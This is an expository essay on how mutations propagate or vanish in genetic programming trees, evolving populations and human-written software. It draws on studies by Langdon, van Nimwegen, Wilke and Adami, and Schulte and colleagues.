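In *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust* (2022), Langdon studied random polynomials with as many as 750,000 operations. He found that a difference could grow as well as shrink on its way up the tree, but the number of tests it affected only fell.

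These results depend on the precision of the arithmetic and the range of the constants. In exact arithmetic, addition would never remove a difference, and multiplication would do so only if the other number was zero. With constants well above 1, multiplication would often magnify a difference instead of shrinking it. More digits would let a difference travel further, but how much further is uncertain. If each level shrank the difference by the same factor, moving from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers would slightly more than double the distance. Langdon and colleagues suggest that the distance may grow much more slowly than the number of bits, but they have not proved it.

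### Operations that pass every disturbance on

In the Fibonacci paper, Langdon goes further and argues that FDP follows directly from information loss and so is inherent in all computing. The two sets of experiments do not establish this, and some simple programs are counterexamples.

The exclusive-or operation (XOR), which is parity for two inputs, loses information because it takes in two bits and gives back one. Yet like any parity rule, it passes on every flip of a single input. The AND operation loses slightly more information: with random inputs, its output holds about 0.81 bits instead of 1. But a chain of 20 AND operations, each with one fresh random input, passes on a flip at its start only about once in a million times, while a chain of XOR operations passes on every flip, however long it is.

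An operation stops a change if it gives the same result for the old and new values while its other inputs stay fixed, so the total information lost is the wrong thing to measure. XOR never stops a change, and neither do exact addition and subtraction, even when a result overflows 32 bits and wraps around. In a tree made only of integer additions, adding 1 to any leaf adds 1 to the output, however deep the leaf is.

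An operation can lose information and still magnify small changes. For example, repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1−x) discards information at every step, since values such as 0.3 and 0.7 give the same result. Yet a small difference between two starting values roughly doubles on average with each step, so a difference of one part in ten billion becomes large after about 33 steps. This program is both deterministic and chaotic, which contradicts Langdon's claim that deterministic programs, unlike the weather, are not chaotic. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered the weather's sensitivity to small changes in 1961 when he restarted a deterministic computer model with 0.506 in place of 0.506127.

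Langdon accepts that reversible programs are an exception. In *The Distribution of Reversible Functions is Normal* (2018), he studied circuits of Toffoli gates, which have three wires and flip the bit on the first if the other two are both on. The full output determines the input, so, as in the rounds of a hash function, two different states can never become the same. A disturbance can escape notice only if it ends up on a spare wire, whose value the user discards.

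The same work shows that a long random program made of ordinary irreversible operations almost certainly loses all information about its input and computes a constant, whereas a long random reversible circuit is equally likely to compute any reversible function. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) describes a similar loss in evolved trees of Boolean operations, where some large subtrees give the same output whatever their leaves contain. Changing those leaves has no effect, but the program's input can't affect the output through them either. A useful program has to let differences in its input affect its output, and a mutation along the path between them has a good chance of affecting the output too.

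Evolution does not seem to need irreversible operations. Langdon evolved circuits of reversible Toffoli gates to act as a multiplexer, which uses two control bits to select one of four data bits. With a population of 500 and mutation alone, four of ten runs found a perfect circuit of five gates. When he allowed 20 gates and six spare wires, all ten runs succeeded. A search that kept a single circuit and accepted only improvements succeeded in none of ten runs with five gates and one of ten with 20. The spare wires may have helped by making some mutations neutral, but Langdon added the gates and wires at the same time, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

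### Memory, loops and side effects

Unlike a tree of pure arithmetic, most software stores values and reads them again later, so a difference that vanishes from one calculation can return from memory in another. If a program multiplies a wrong total by zero, the product is right, but the total is still wrong if the program prints it later. Langdon and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary programs have such side effects, but still expect information loss to protect these programs, because they usually reduce large amounts of internal data to a small visible output.

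Loops can repair an error or preserve it. *Correctness Attraction* (Danglot, Preux and colleagues, 2016) describes a loop that counts down from a starting number. At each step it divides the counter by 4, drops the remainder and merges the result into a running value with OR, which can turn bits on but never off. When the loop starts from 8, the running value should become 2 and then 3. If the counter is briefly 8 instead of 7 at the second step, the running value stays at 2, but the next step adds the missing bit and the final answer is correct. When the loop starts from 3, the answer should be 0. If the counter is briefly 4 at the first step, it turns on a bit that should be off, and no later step can turn it off. For starting numbers up to 100, only 5 of 4,950 such disturbances gave a wrong answer.

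Whole programs failed more often when disturbed. Danglot and colleagues tested ten Java programs of 42 to 568 lines, including a sorting routine, a sudoku solver and several encryption programs. In each run they either added 1 to an integer or changed a true/false value, once, and then checked the full output. Of 2,917,701 disturbed runs, 67.76% gave a correct result. This is strong evidence that Edsger Dijkstra's picture of software, in which the smallest change can be disastrous, does not describe the typical case. Almost a third of the runs failed, compared with about 0.3% of the disturbances in Langdon's Fibonacci trees.

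The most serious counter-evidence comes from real bugs. Jahangirova and colleagues compared faulty and corrected versions of methods (the small units of code that make up a Java program) from six open-source projects. In 53.8% of the 258,372 runs they recorded, the bug changed something visible outside the method. In the rest, it never altered a value. They found no run in which an altered value disappeared before the method finished.

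Artificial mutations in single methods altered a value that never reached the output in 3.7% of runs, or about 7% of the runs in which the mutation altered a value. In whole-program runs with real bugs, the rate was 11.4%, but this comes from 528 runs of one program, a compiler, and 4 of the 22 bugs tested produced all the cases. Still, Langdon's account predicts a higher rate for a whole program than for single methods, because an altered value has to pass through more operations. Earlier studies, mostly of C programs, found rates from about 10% to 78%.

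The structure of the methods explains much of the result. Many bug fixes changed the line that returned the answer, or added a check that returned early, so no code between the fault and the output could mask it. In other methods, the code after the fault preserved every difference. In a running sum, for example, a wrong term makes the total wrong unless another error cancels it.

The bugs are also subject to a selection effect, because developers had noticed and fixed them, and a bug whose effects usually vanish is less likely to be noticed. Jahangirova and colleagues kept only the artificial mutations that some test could detect. Langdon's figure of 99.7% includes every node, and most of those nodes never affected any test. The two kinds of study therefore measure different things. Almost every change deep inside a bloated evolved tree disappears, but a change that alters a value in a short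 method written by a programmer usually reaches the output.

Even in deep programs, a fault can go undetected for reasons other than its distance from the test. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) describes a study in which the researchers first blamed undetected faults on this distance. They dropped the explanation because they had never measured the distance, and because it was the same in two cases where the tests performed differently. The tests missed the faults because the expected answer had shifted along with the fault.

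Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) compare shallow and deep programs more directly in *Measuring the Checker*. They inserted thousands of faults into graphics-processor code for neural networks, some into single operations and some into 48 whole networks. Among faults that at least one valid input could expose, the standard check missed 16.9% in single operations and 17.3% in whole networks. Counting faults that no input has yet exposed raises the figures to about 26% and 43%, but some of those extra faults may be harmless rewrites. Faults were hardest to detect in deep networks that repeat the same kind of layer. Far fewer went undetected in networks of similar depth with many normalization steps, which rescale the values passing through.

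Some of the faults that Du and colleagues counted as missed did reach the output. The check accepts errors of up to about 0.01, and in one task the correct outputs averaged 0.0000025, so a program that returned only zeros would pass. Depth may increase the chance that a fault is missed, but the kind of operation and the precision of the check can matter more.

### Long programs that lose little information

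A more recent result makes information loss look less central. In *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming* (2026), Langdon evolved programs to predict a chaotic sequence of numbers. Each program was a list of arithmetic instructions that read and wrote values in a small set of storage slots called registers. Runs lasted up to 100,000 generations and produced programs of up to 4 million instructions. Long programs with high fitness typically tolerated both crossover and random mutation, as his account would predict, but almost all of their instructions lost no information and only moved it from one register to another.

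Information here means entropy, the number of bits needed to describe how a program's values vary across the tests. If a value is different on each of 16 equally likely tests, it has 4 bits of entropy. If an instruction maps those 16 values to 8, two to each, 3 bits remain. An irreversible instruction may lose no entropy on a given set of tests. Addition, for example, is irreversible because different pairs of numbers can have the same sum, but it loses entropy only if two of the tests produce such pairs.

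The programs as a whole did lose entropy, which fell steadily towards that of the correct answers. Since most instructions lost none, a small minority must account for the fall. The same minority might also absorb most disturbances, or many disturbances might end up in registers that no longer affect the answer. Either would make a program robust without the gradual loss at every level that the polynomials showed. Length alone would then be a poor predictor of how well a program tolerates mutation, since a million instructions that only move information around could pass a disturbance on to the output.

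## How evolution makes systems tolerant of mutation

Langdon scored his Fibonacci trees only on their answers, yet they evolved to tolerate almost any single disturbance. Selection can increase robustness even when the fitness score doesn't measure it, because many offspring carry mutations. A parent whose mutated offspring still work leaves more descendants than an equally fit parent whose mutated offspring fail.

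### Drift towards well-connected genotypes

Suppose a genotype has two bits, and 00, 01 and 11 work equally well while 10 is lethal. Single mutations link the working genotypes into a chain, 00–01–11, which is a neutral network. Both neighbours of 01 work, but 00 and 11 each have one working neighbour and one lethal one. The unweighted average is (1 + 2 + 1)/3, or about 1.33 working neighbours per genotype.

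If a large population starts with a third on each genotype in this chain, 01 at first gains as many mutants as it loses, because half the mutants from each end land on it. Each end gains only half as many as it loses, so the share on 01 grows until it reaches 41%, with 29% on each end. The average individual then has 0.41 × 2 + 0.59 × 1 = 1.41 working neighbours.

The general rule comes from van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen, in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*. Let P be the share of the population on each genotype. Once the shares have settled, they satisfy

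$$\lambda P_s = \sum_{t} P_t$$

where the sum runs over the neutral neighbours t of genotype s. The shares are therefore an eigenvector of the network's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for every pair of genotypes that a single mutation links and a 0 everywhere else. The number λ is the largest eigenvalue of that matrix, and it equals the average number of neutral neighbours per individual. For the chain, λ is √2, or 1.41:

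$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\\sqrt{2}\\1\end{pmatrix}=\sqrt{2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\\sqrt{2}\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The mutation rate does not appear in this result, but the result holds only if the population size times the mutation rate is well above 1, so that the population occupies many genotypes at once. If the product is far below 1, the whole population shares one genotype and occasionally moves to a neighbouring one. In the long run it spends equal time on every genotype in the network, and the average goes back to 1.33. The derivation also assumes that genotypes outside the network are much less fit and rarely mutate back into it.

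Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the rule on simulated RNA molecules of 18 letters, each of which has 54 possible single mutants. They listed all 51,028 sequences in one neutral network, whose members all fold into the same shape. These sequences have 12.0 neutral neighbours on average, and the network's largest eigenvalue is 15.7. Simulated populations converged on an average of 15.7 neutral neighbours whether they started from robust or fragile sequences, though population size times mutation rate had to reach about 500 for the full effect. Evolution therefore raised R, the fraction of neighbours that are neutral, from the network average of 0.22 to 0.29, which means most mutations still changed the shape.

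The gain in robustness depends on how unevenly neutral neighbours are distributed among genotypes. If every genotype has about the same number, the population has no better-connected region to move to and develops no significant extra robustness (*Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes*). The process can also be slow. According to *Neutral networks of genotypes* (2010), the time a population needs to settle is inversely proportional to the mutation rate.

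Bloom, Lu and colleagues (2007), in *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*, tested the prediction on a real protein, the enzyme cytochrome P450. In each generation they copied its gene with an average of 1.4 random mutations and kept any variant with at least 75% of the original activity. In one experiment they tested 435 mutants per generation and pooled all the survivors. In 22 others they kept a single sequence and replaced it only if its mutant met this threshold. After 15 generations, 50% of random mutants from the large population still worked, compared with 39% after 25 generations in populations of one. Proteins from the large population were also more stable, so they could tolerate more harmful mutations before they unfolded.

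The large population was run only once, but its result agrees with the theory, and both arms had the same selection rule and mutation rate. Bloom and colleagues estimate that population size times mutation rate is about 10 to 100 for a typical bacterial protein and higher for many viruses. This product is probably too small in humans and other multicellular organisms, so this process is unlikely to explain whatever robustness human proteins have.

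### Survival of the flattest

Robustness can outweigh a difference in replication speed. *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) compares two strains in which every mutation is either neutral or lethal. One mutation in ten is neutral in strain A and one in five in strain B. If half of all offspring carry a mutation, 55% of A's offspring survive and 60% of B's, so B grows about 1.1 times as fast. If nearly all offspring carry a mutation, B grows twice as fast.

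Now let A copy itself 1.5 times as fast as B. If u is the share of offspring with a mutation, B wins when

$$1 - 0.8u > 1.5\,(1 - 0.9u)$$

which requires u to be above 0.91. Biologists call this outcome "survival of the flattest", because the winner occupies a low, broad peak in fitness instead of a high, narrow one. The name suggests an exception to survival of the fittest, but *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* argues that robustness is simply one component of fitness, alongside the speed of copying.

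A formula that Kimura and Maruyama published in 1966 made the effect easy to overlook. The formula gives the average fitness of an asexual population as e^(−μ) times that of its fastest-replicating member, where μ is the number of mutations per copy. With one mutation per copy, the average is 37% of the maximum, whatever the genotype. As Wilke and Adami point out, the formula assumes that the fastest genotype has no neutral mutations, so it can't account for differences in robustness.

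The first demonstration used digital organisms, which are short programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for space and processing time. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, researchers evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. After 1,000 generations, the strains from the low-mutation populations tended to copy themselves faster. The researchers then held contests between the strains in the 12 pairs with the largest difference in speed. The faster strain was at least 50% faster in every pair and more than ten times as fast in two. It won every contest at low mutation rates but lost every one at high rates.

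The slower strain won only at very high mutation rates. In one pair, it began to win at about 1.25 mutations per copy, a rate at which most offspring carry at least one mutation. Some RNA viruses mutate about that often, but a genome that rarely mutates would gain almost nothing from the same robustness.

In 2003 Wilke and Adami found no clear proof that slower but more robust viruses could outcompete faster ones at high mutation rates. Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues then confirmed that they could in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (2007), using two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus. Robust populations do not always win, though. In simulations in *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, fragile populations quickly beat robust ones in every pairing except one, in which the fragile population was already close to the highest mutation rate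 it could survive.

How the digital organisms became robust is less clear than why. They became more robust even when the experimenters held genome length fixed, so they did not need extra inert code. Wilke and Adami suggest that evolution rewrote the same functions in a more fault-tolerant way, sometimes by adding redundancy and sometimes by giving up highly optimised features. In living things, one gene can also protect others from the effects of mutations. The gene for Hsp90, a protein that helps unstable proteins keep working, may be an example.

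A larger experiment suggests a more complicated role for population size. For *Effects of Population Size and Mutation Rate* (2007), Elena, Wilke and colleagues evolved 160 populations of digital organisms for 10,000 generations and measured the robustness of the most common genotype in each. Robustness tended to rise with the mutation rate, as expected, but it tended to fall as populations grew. This fits an earlier hypothesis by Krakauer and Plotkin that mechanisms for masking harmful mutations are useful in small populations, where chance allows those mutations to spread. In a large population, selection removes harmful mutations more efficiently, and masking them only hinders this removal.

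This experiment applied a different kind of selection from that used by Bloom and colleagues, which could explain why the results look opposite. Bloom and colleagues accepted every protein above a fixed threshold, so a better enzyme had no advantage, and only robustness could favor one surviving protein over another. The digital organisms could keep gaining fitness. Fitter genotypes tended to be less robust, and Elena and colleagues attribute part of the effect of population size to this relationship. The eigenvalue rule describes a population whose fitness has stopped rising, so it need not hold while fitness is still increasing.

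### Regularities in how genotypes produce phenotypes

Both effects need a supply of neutral mutations. Biologists have looked for the source of that supply in the map from genotypes to phenotypes, using models of RNA folding, proteins, gene networks and body shapes. Srivastava and colleagues list several regularities that recur in these maps:

- There are many more genotypes than phenotypes.
- A few phenotypes have enormous numbers of genotypes, and most have very few.
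- The robustness of a phenotype grows with the logarithm of its frequency, meaning its share of all genotypes.
- Phenotypes that are more robust also tend to have more different phenotypes within one mutation of them.
- Most phenotypes lie within a few mutations of any genotype.
- Simple phenotypes, which take little information to describe, are far more common than complex ones.

The logarithm makes rare phenotypes much more robust than chance would. If ρ is the robustness of a phenotype and f its frequency, then

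$$\rho \approx a + b \log f$$

with a and b depending on the map. Under random assignment ρ would simply equal f, so a phenotype a thousand times rarer would be a thousand times less robust. With the logarithm, it loses only a fixed amount. The RNA network shows how large the difference can be. There are about 69 billion RNA sequences of 18 letters, and only about 200 million have letters that could pair up as the target shape requires. At most 0.3% of all sequences can therefore have that shape, yet an average of 22% of the single mutants in the network keep it.

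A likely reason is that many sites in a genotype do not affect the phenotype, or do so only when other sites are in a particular state. If 10 of 50 binary sites are free to vary, every working genotype has at least 10 neutral neighbours, and the phenotype has at least 2^10, or 1,024, genotypes. Each further free site adds one neutral neighbour but doubles the number of genotypes, so robustness grows with the logarithm of frequency.

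### Whether robustness helps or hinders evolution

Robust systems such as proteins have evolved a great variety of new functions, even though robustness would seem to slow evolution. Fewer mutations change the phenotype of a robust genotype, so fewer can improve it.

In 2008, the biologist Andreas Wagner proposed a way to reconcile robustness with evolvability by defining evolvability separately for genotypes and phenotypes. A genotype's evolvability is the number of different phenotypes within one mutation of it. A phenotype's evolvability is the number of different phenotypes within one mutation of any genotype that produces it. Robustness reduces genotype evolvability but can increase phenotype evolvability, because robust phenotypes tend to have far larger neutral networks.

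Suppose every genotype has 100 neighbours. A fragile phenotype with 100 genotypes and a robustness of 0.2 has 80 mutations per genotype that lead out of its network, or 8,000 in total. A robust phenotype with a million genotypes and a robustness of 0.8 has only 20 such mutations per genotype, but 20 million in total. A population can drift across the larger network without losing fitness, and different mutations lead out of it from different places. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) describes how this drift builds up genetic variation that has no effect until a further mutation exposes it.

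Srivastava and colleagues give this advantage a simple form for the case where each phenotype receives a random fitness. If a connected neutral network touches ε other phenotypes, it is a local peak only if its own fitness is the highest of the ε + 1, so

$$P(\text{peak}) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon + 1}$$

A network that touches 9 other phenotypes has a 10% chance of being a dead end, and one that touches 999 has a 0.1% chance.

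Wagner's argument requires that exits in different parts of the network lead to different phenotypes. If all 20 million led to the same few, drifting would add nothing. The argument also requires that evolution accept neutral changes. In the simulations in *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025), a search that rejected every neutral mutation still found some simpler targets but never learned a parity function at any size tested.

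The population also needs enough time to cross the network. Srivastava and colleagues describe a model of body shapes in which 32% of simulated searches were still wandering after a million steps, often on large neutral plateaus. A population that does find a way out tends to reach common phenotypes first. In one RNA model, a common phenotype took over even though a rarer, fitter one was also within reach.

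A robust protein also has an immediate advantage that does not depend on drift. Many mutations that give a protein a new function also make it less stable. Bloom and colleagues cite experiments in which a protein with extra stability could acquire such mutations without unfolding.

Ikeda, Kaneko and Hatakeyama (2026), in *Global geometry of the genotype—phenotype map illuminates a trade-off*, show a drawback of robustness in a model small enough to examine completely. Each genotype consists of 15 interactions between six elements. Each interaction is either positive or negative, so there are 32,768 possible genotypes. Random noise lets one genotype produce different phenotypes. Genotypes that reliably produced the right phenotype tended to lie deep inside the region of high fitness, where most mutations did little harm. Less reliable genotypes tended to lie near the edge, within easier reach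 of phenotypes that suited other environments. Stronger noise favoured the robust interior when the environment stayed the same, but selection favoured the edge when the environment changed often.

Whether robustness helps a population adapt depends on how much time it has. A robust population that must change within a few generations has few useful variants nearby. Over a longer period, it can reach a wider range of variants than a fragile one, provided that its neutral network is large and varied.

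### Why evolved programs fill with inert code

Programs evolved by genetic programming (GP) can easily become robust because they can grow. According to *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025), early studies found that most of the code in evolved programs does nothing. GP researchers call this code "introns", after the stretches of DNA that cells cut out before they make a protein. One prominent explanation of the growth, known as bloat, is that introns shield the useful code. Walter Tackett, an early GP researcher, credited this idea to the programmer Andrew Singleton.

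Crossover usually replaces one randomly chosen subtree per child, so nodes that do no useful work shield the ones that do. Suppose 100 nodes do the useful work, and half of the crossovers that hit them break the program. In a tree of 200 nodes, crossover hits the useful part half the time, so 75% of children still work. In a tree of 10,000 nodes, it hits that part only 1% of the time, so 99.5% of children still work. Both parents have the same score, but the larger one leaves more working offspring, which inherit its size. Selection for high scores therefore favours larger programs even if the score doesn't depend on size.

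This protection depends on each child receiving one change, however large the program is. If every node instead mutated with a probability of one in a thousand, the 100 useful nodes would escape mutation about 90% of the time in both trees. Inert code would receive many mutations without reducing the number that hit the useful nodes. Copying errors in DNA are closer to these per-node mutations, so bloat is a poor model for how inert DNA might protect a genome.

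### A hundred thousand generations on a multiplexer

*Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* studies bloat over far longer runs than is usual in GP. Langdon evolved trees to compute the six-input multiplexer, the same task he used for his reversible circuits. There are 64 possible inputs, so a perfect program scores 64. The trees used four logical operations, and crossover was the only source of variation. His main runs had a population of 500 and ended when a tree reached a million nodes.

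In a typical run, every program in the population had a perfect score by generation 312, but the trees kept growing. One tree at generation 400 had 15,495 instructions, of which 111 affected the output. At generation 4,000 the trees ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes, yet all the useful code in the population fitted into the same 721 positions near the root. Nearly every tree shared 82 of those nodes.

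Around this core were subtrees that always gave the same output. The AND of a bit and its opposite, for example, is always 0, and the AND of 0 with anything else is also 0. Many such constants evolved, some with hundreds of thousands of useless instructions beneath them. In the 500 generations after the population first reached a perfect score, 99.6% of crossovers changed only code beneath a constant, and fewer than one in 200 of these produced a child with a lower score. The remaining crossovers, about two per generation, could change the core, and roughly 40% of them produced a worse child.

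Even a few failures kept the trees growing. Crossover breaks small trees more often, and 90% of the failed children inherited their root from a parent of below-average size. Since failed children rarely reproduced, each generation lost slightly more small trees than large ones.

Langdon proposed a rough limit to this growth. Once the average tree is larger than the population size multiplied by the size of the core, crossover hits fewer than one core per generation. Almost every child then has a perfect score, so selection can't favor some trees over others, and tree size drifts at random. With 500 trees and a core of 497 nodes, the limit would be about 250,000 nodes.

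To test this, he ran ten populations of 50 trees for 100,000 generations without capping their size. He expected growth to stop at about 25,000 nodes. The largest trees reached between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes, but they did not last, and the median population averaged 42,507 nodes per tree. This supports a loose limit on growth, but it is weaker evidence about long-term progress, because only two of the ten small populations ever solved the problem.

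### Up to a million generations on a polynomial

The multiplexer is a poor test of continued improvement because its score has only 65 possible values and cannot rise once it is perfect. *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions* (Langdon and Banzhaf, 2019) instead had programs approximate the polynomial x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² at 48 points between −1 and 1. Fitness was the average error, so a program could improve in steps of almost any size.

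| Population | Runs | Generations reached | Improvements per run | Largest tree, in nodes | Runs within 0.01 at all 48 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 | under 10,000 | 389 to 3,583 | 15 million | 9 |
| 500 | 6 | 23,937 to 111,582 | 664 to 5,852 | 400 million | 3 |
| 48 | 11 | 143,251 to 1,000,000 | 3 to 2,921 | 397 million | 0 |

In the larger populations, improvements became smaller and less frequent but did not stop. One population of 500 last improved in generation 108,763, fewer than 3,000 generations before its trees outgrew the available memory. By then its trees often all had exactly the same fitness, as they did in 30% of that run's generations.

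The million-generation runs are much weaker evidence of continued progress. Only four populations, each of 48 trees, got that far, and they found just 3, 7, 8 and 11 improvements. In one, the best program from generation 19 onwards ignored its input and always returned 0.077. The other seven small populations stopped early because their trees filled the memory, but some of them had done much better. One found 2,921 improvements, the last in generation 752,071, in a tree of 13 million nodes.

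A million generations with a population of 48 trees tests only 48 million programs. A population of 500 tests about as many in 100,000 generations (50 million), as does a population of 4,000 in 10,000 generations (40 million). The larger populations found much better programs with about the same number of tests.

Langdon's linear GP runs, whose programs grew to as many as 4 million instructions, also kept improving, typically finding hundreds of improvements in their later stages (Langdon, 2025, *Open-Ended Evolution with Linear Genetic Programming*). The long programs in Langdon's 2026 account were also robust, so great length and high robustness did not stop improvement.

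### Lenski's bacteria and the slowing of progress

Langdon modelled these runs on an experiment with bacteria. In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski began growing populations of *E. coli* in an unchanging laboratory environment, and they have passed 75,000 generations. They still acquire beneficial mutations, although the rate of improvement has fallen. Langdon and Banzhaf see the same pattern in their polynomial runs.

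*E. coli* and the GP trees differ in how much of their genetic material is useful. *E. coli* has 4.6 million base pairs of DNA, most of which code for proteins. The polynomial trees had up to 87 times as many nodes as *E. coli* has base pairs, for a task that a programmer could do in one line of code. The fitness tests differ too. Bacteria compete directly, so a mutation that slightly speeds up growth can spread. A GP system compares programs on a fixed set of tests, and if a change alters none of the answers, selection cannot act on it.

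*Evolving Open Complexity* (2021) attributes the slowdown in genetic programming (GP) to selection being unable to act on most changes deep in a program. Failed disruption propagation (FDP) hides these changes from selection, so evolution moves among them at random.

This must account for part of the slowdown, because a mutation that never affects the score cannot improve it. But progress would slow even without this effect. In Fisher's model, a mutation of a given size is less likely to help an organism that is closer to its optimum, and a program whose error is already 0.0001 cannot improve much further. The bacteria's progress has also slowed, though they have no deeply nested trees. Separating the two causes would require comparing deep and shallow programs that had reached the same error.

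### Many shallow programs close to their environment

Langdon's remedy in *Evolving Open Complexity* is to evolve a large number of shallow programs side by side instead of one deep one. The design is modelled on the inside of a cell, where folded membranes pack a large surface into a small space. Gaps between the programs would carry data in and out with little or no processing, so little information would be lost on the way. An illustration in the paper arranges 1,300 small programs this way, with an average depth of about nine levels. Most places where a mutation could occur would be within 10 to 100 levels of the environment that determines fitness.

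That range depends on the operations the programs use. Langdon (2023) found that trees of ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic were most evolvable at depths of 10 to 100. For integer programs such as the Fibonacci trees, he estimated depths of only five to seven levels.

The 2023 work also tried part of the idea, with mixed results. It used a branching, higher-precision network to combine data from an ensemble of evolved programs. The connections still lost some information, especially in early generations, and the population converged early on solutions that may not have been the best available. Thousands of small improvements came later, but some were in ensemble members that had become bloated. Changes deep inside the trees still had no visible effect.

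This does not establish that many shallow programs improve for longer than one deep program of the same total size. Langdon and Hulme (2024) still present the design as a proposal in *Sustaining Evolution for Shallow Embodied Intelligence*. If the design works, it will be by giving up some robustness. More mutations reach the output in a shallow program, and since most mutations with a visible effect are harmful, more offspring will fail.

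## How much mutation ordinary software tolerates

Programmers write ordinary software rather than evolving it through mutation and selection, so testing how it responds to mutations can show whether a program needs an evolutionary history to become robust.

Schulte and colleagues mutated 22 programs totaling about 150,000 lines of C. Fourteen were production programs, such as the search tool grep. Four came from a collection that testing researchers maintain for its unusually thorough tests, and four were short sorting routines. Each mutation copied a piece of code to a random place, deleted a piece, or swapped two pieces, so none introduced new code. A piece was either a C statement, including any statements nested inside it, or one instruction in the assembly code that the compiler produces.

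Schulte and colleagues took two precautions to avoid overstating how much mutation the software tolerates. They mutated only code that at least one test runs, and they counted mutants as one if they compiled to the same optimised code.

On average, 36.8% of mutants passed every test. The rate was lowest, at 21.2%, for merge sort in assembly and for the source code of a small text-processing program, and highest, at 90.4%, for the assembly code of an image library. In most of the programs, most mutations broke something, whereas 99.7% of disturbances had no effect on Langdon's Fibonacci trees.

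Program size made little difference. The audio encoder oggenc has 59,094 lines of C and bubble sort has 34, yet 33.4% of source mutants passed in oggenc and 27.3% in bubble sort. Seven of the 14 production programs have a source-level figure of exactly 33.3%, which is a reason for caution about these results. This is unlikely to be chance, and since there were three kinds of mutation, it may come from how the experiment sampled or counted mutants.

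The sorting routines are under 40 lines long, yet more than a quarter of their source mutants still passed. A simple explanation is that any program can be written in many ways, some of which are one small edit apart. Schulte and colleagues suggest that software did evolve in a sense, because programmers have spent decades copying, editing and discarding code, and whatever survived had to withstand their mistakes. The results for such short programs make that explanation look unnecessary.

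The programming language also matters. When Schulte and colleagues compiled the same sorting algorithms from several languages, 39.5% of the assembly mutants from C++ passed, compared with 18.6% of those from OCaml. The choice of algorithm had a smaller effect, with average pass rates between 24.6% and 31.8%.

### Several mutations in a row

Schulte and colleagues also mutated insertion sort repeatedly, discarding every mutant that failed a test. After 250 rounds they had 100 programs that still sorted correctly, each 250 mutations away from an original with only 175 instructions. Robustness rose over the rounds, as the theory of van Nimwegen and colleagues predicts for a population that drifts across a neutral network. Some of the rise came from useless extra instructions. When they rejected any mutant longer than the original, robustness still rose, but only slightly.

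Without that filter, mutations soon break a program. *Program transformation landscapes for automated program modification using Gin* (Petke, Alexander and colleagues, 2023) sampled a million patches to ten Java projects, each with one to five random edits. Of the patches that changed one statement, 12% to 34% passed the tests, compared with only 2% to 6% of those that made five such changes.

If each edit independently had a 34% chance of being harmless, about 0.5% of five-edit patches would pass, rather than 2%. The actual rate is higher partly because all the edits in a patch fell within the same method, and some methods tolerate far more edits than others. Edits can also cancel out. In nearly a third of the five-edit patches that passed, one edit had broken the program and a later one had repaired it, often by undoing the change or deleting the code around it.

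### Mutants that fix hidden bugs

A neutral mutant sometimes behaves better than the original program on inputs that no test covers. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and wrote a separate test for each bug. For each program, they then generated 5,000 mutants that passed the original tests, without using the new tests. In eight programs, at least one mutant also passed a new test. In total, the mutants fixed 12 of the 55 bugs.

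Only 3% of the fixes changed the faulty line, and 88% were more than five lines away from it. Most changed another part of the program so that the bug no longer had an effect. Biologists call such changes compensatory mutations, and in nature they are also much more common than direct reversals.

However, only 207 of the 55,000 mutants fixed anything, and 176 of those came from three programs. Generating up to 20,000 mutants per program did not help. The experiment also depended on the original tests missing the planted bugs, and tests that miss those bugs can also miss new damage.

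### Whether the tests miss real damage

Software engineers usually use these figures to judge a program's tests. In mutation testing, as Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) explain in *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale*, engineers plant small faults in a program to see how many its tests detect. A mutant that passes may therefore indicate a gap in the tests rather than a robust program.

Schulte and colleagues chose programs with very different tests so that they could check this.

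| Programs | Share of statements that the tests run | Average share of mutants that pass | Lowest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 sorting routines | 100% | 26.7% | 21.2% |
| 4 from the testing collection | 82% to 96% | 29.8% | 21.2% |
| 14 production programs | 38% on average | 43.7% | 22.1% |

They conclude that test quality makes relatively little difference. The lowest figures support this, since every program tolerated at least about 21% of mutations, however good its tests were. The averages support it less, because production programs tolerated 17 percentage points more mutations than the sorting routines, and weaker tests probably explain part of that gap, although the programs also differ in size and purpose.

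A test can also run a line of code without checking what the line does. To show how much the checking matters, Schulte and colleagues wrote a test for bubble sort that checked only that the program compiled and finished without crashing. About 85% of mutants passed it, while about 27% passed the proper tests.

They then examined 35 neutral mutants of bubble sort by hand, and all 35 still sorted correctly:

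- 12 printed different spacing between the numbers.
- 10 changed internal variables in ways that did not matter.
- 6 did extra or redundant work.
- 7 made other harmless changes, such as removing an optimisation.

At least 29 of the 35 behaved differently from the original, yet none violated the specification, which required only sorted numbers separated by white space. This is good evidence that many neutral mutants are correct programs, but whether they count as correct depends on how strict the specification is. If it also required the original spacing, the 12 mutants that changed the spacing would fail, and bubble sort's robustness would drop from about 27% to 18%.

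Bubble sort is also about the easiest program to check by hand. Nobody checked the web servers and image libraries by hand, and these have far longer specifications and tests that ran less than half of the code on average.

In *Ripples of a Mutation*, Du, Palepu and Jones (2024) made 43,577 small mutations to ten Java projects and compared the memory of the mutated and original programs over 1.1 million test runs. To show how a test can miss a mutation's effect, they give the example of an account that pays for a month's membership. A mutation changes "less than" to "less than or equal to", so the program cancels the membership as soon as the balance reaches zero. The test still passes because it checks the balance but not the membership.

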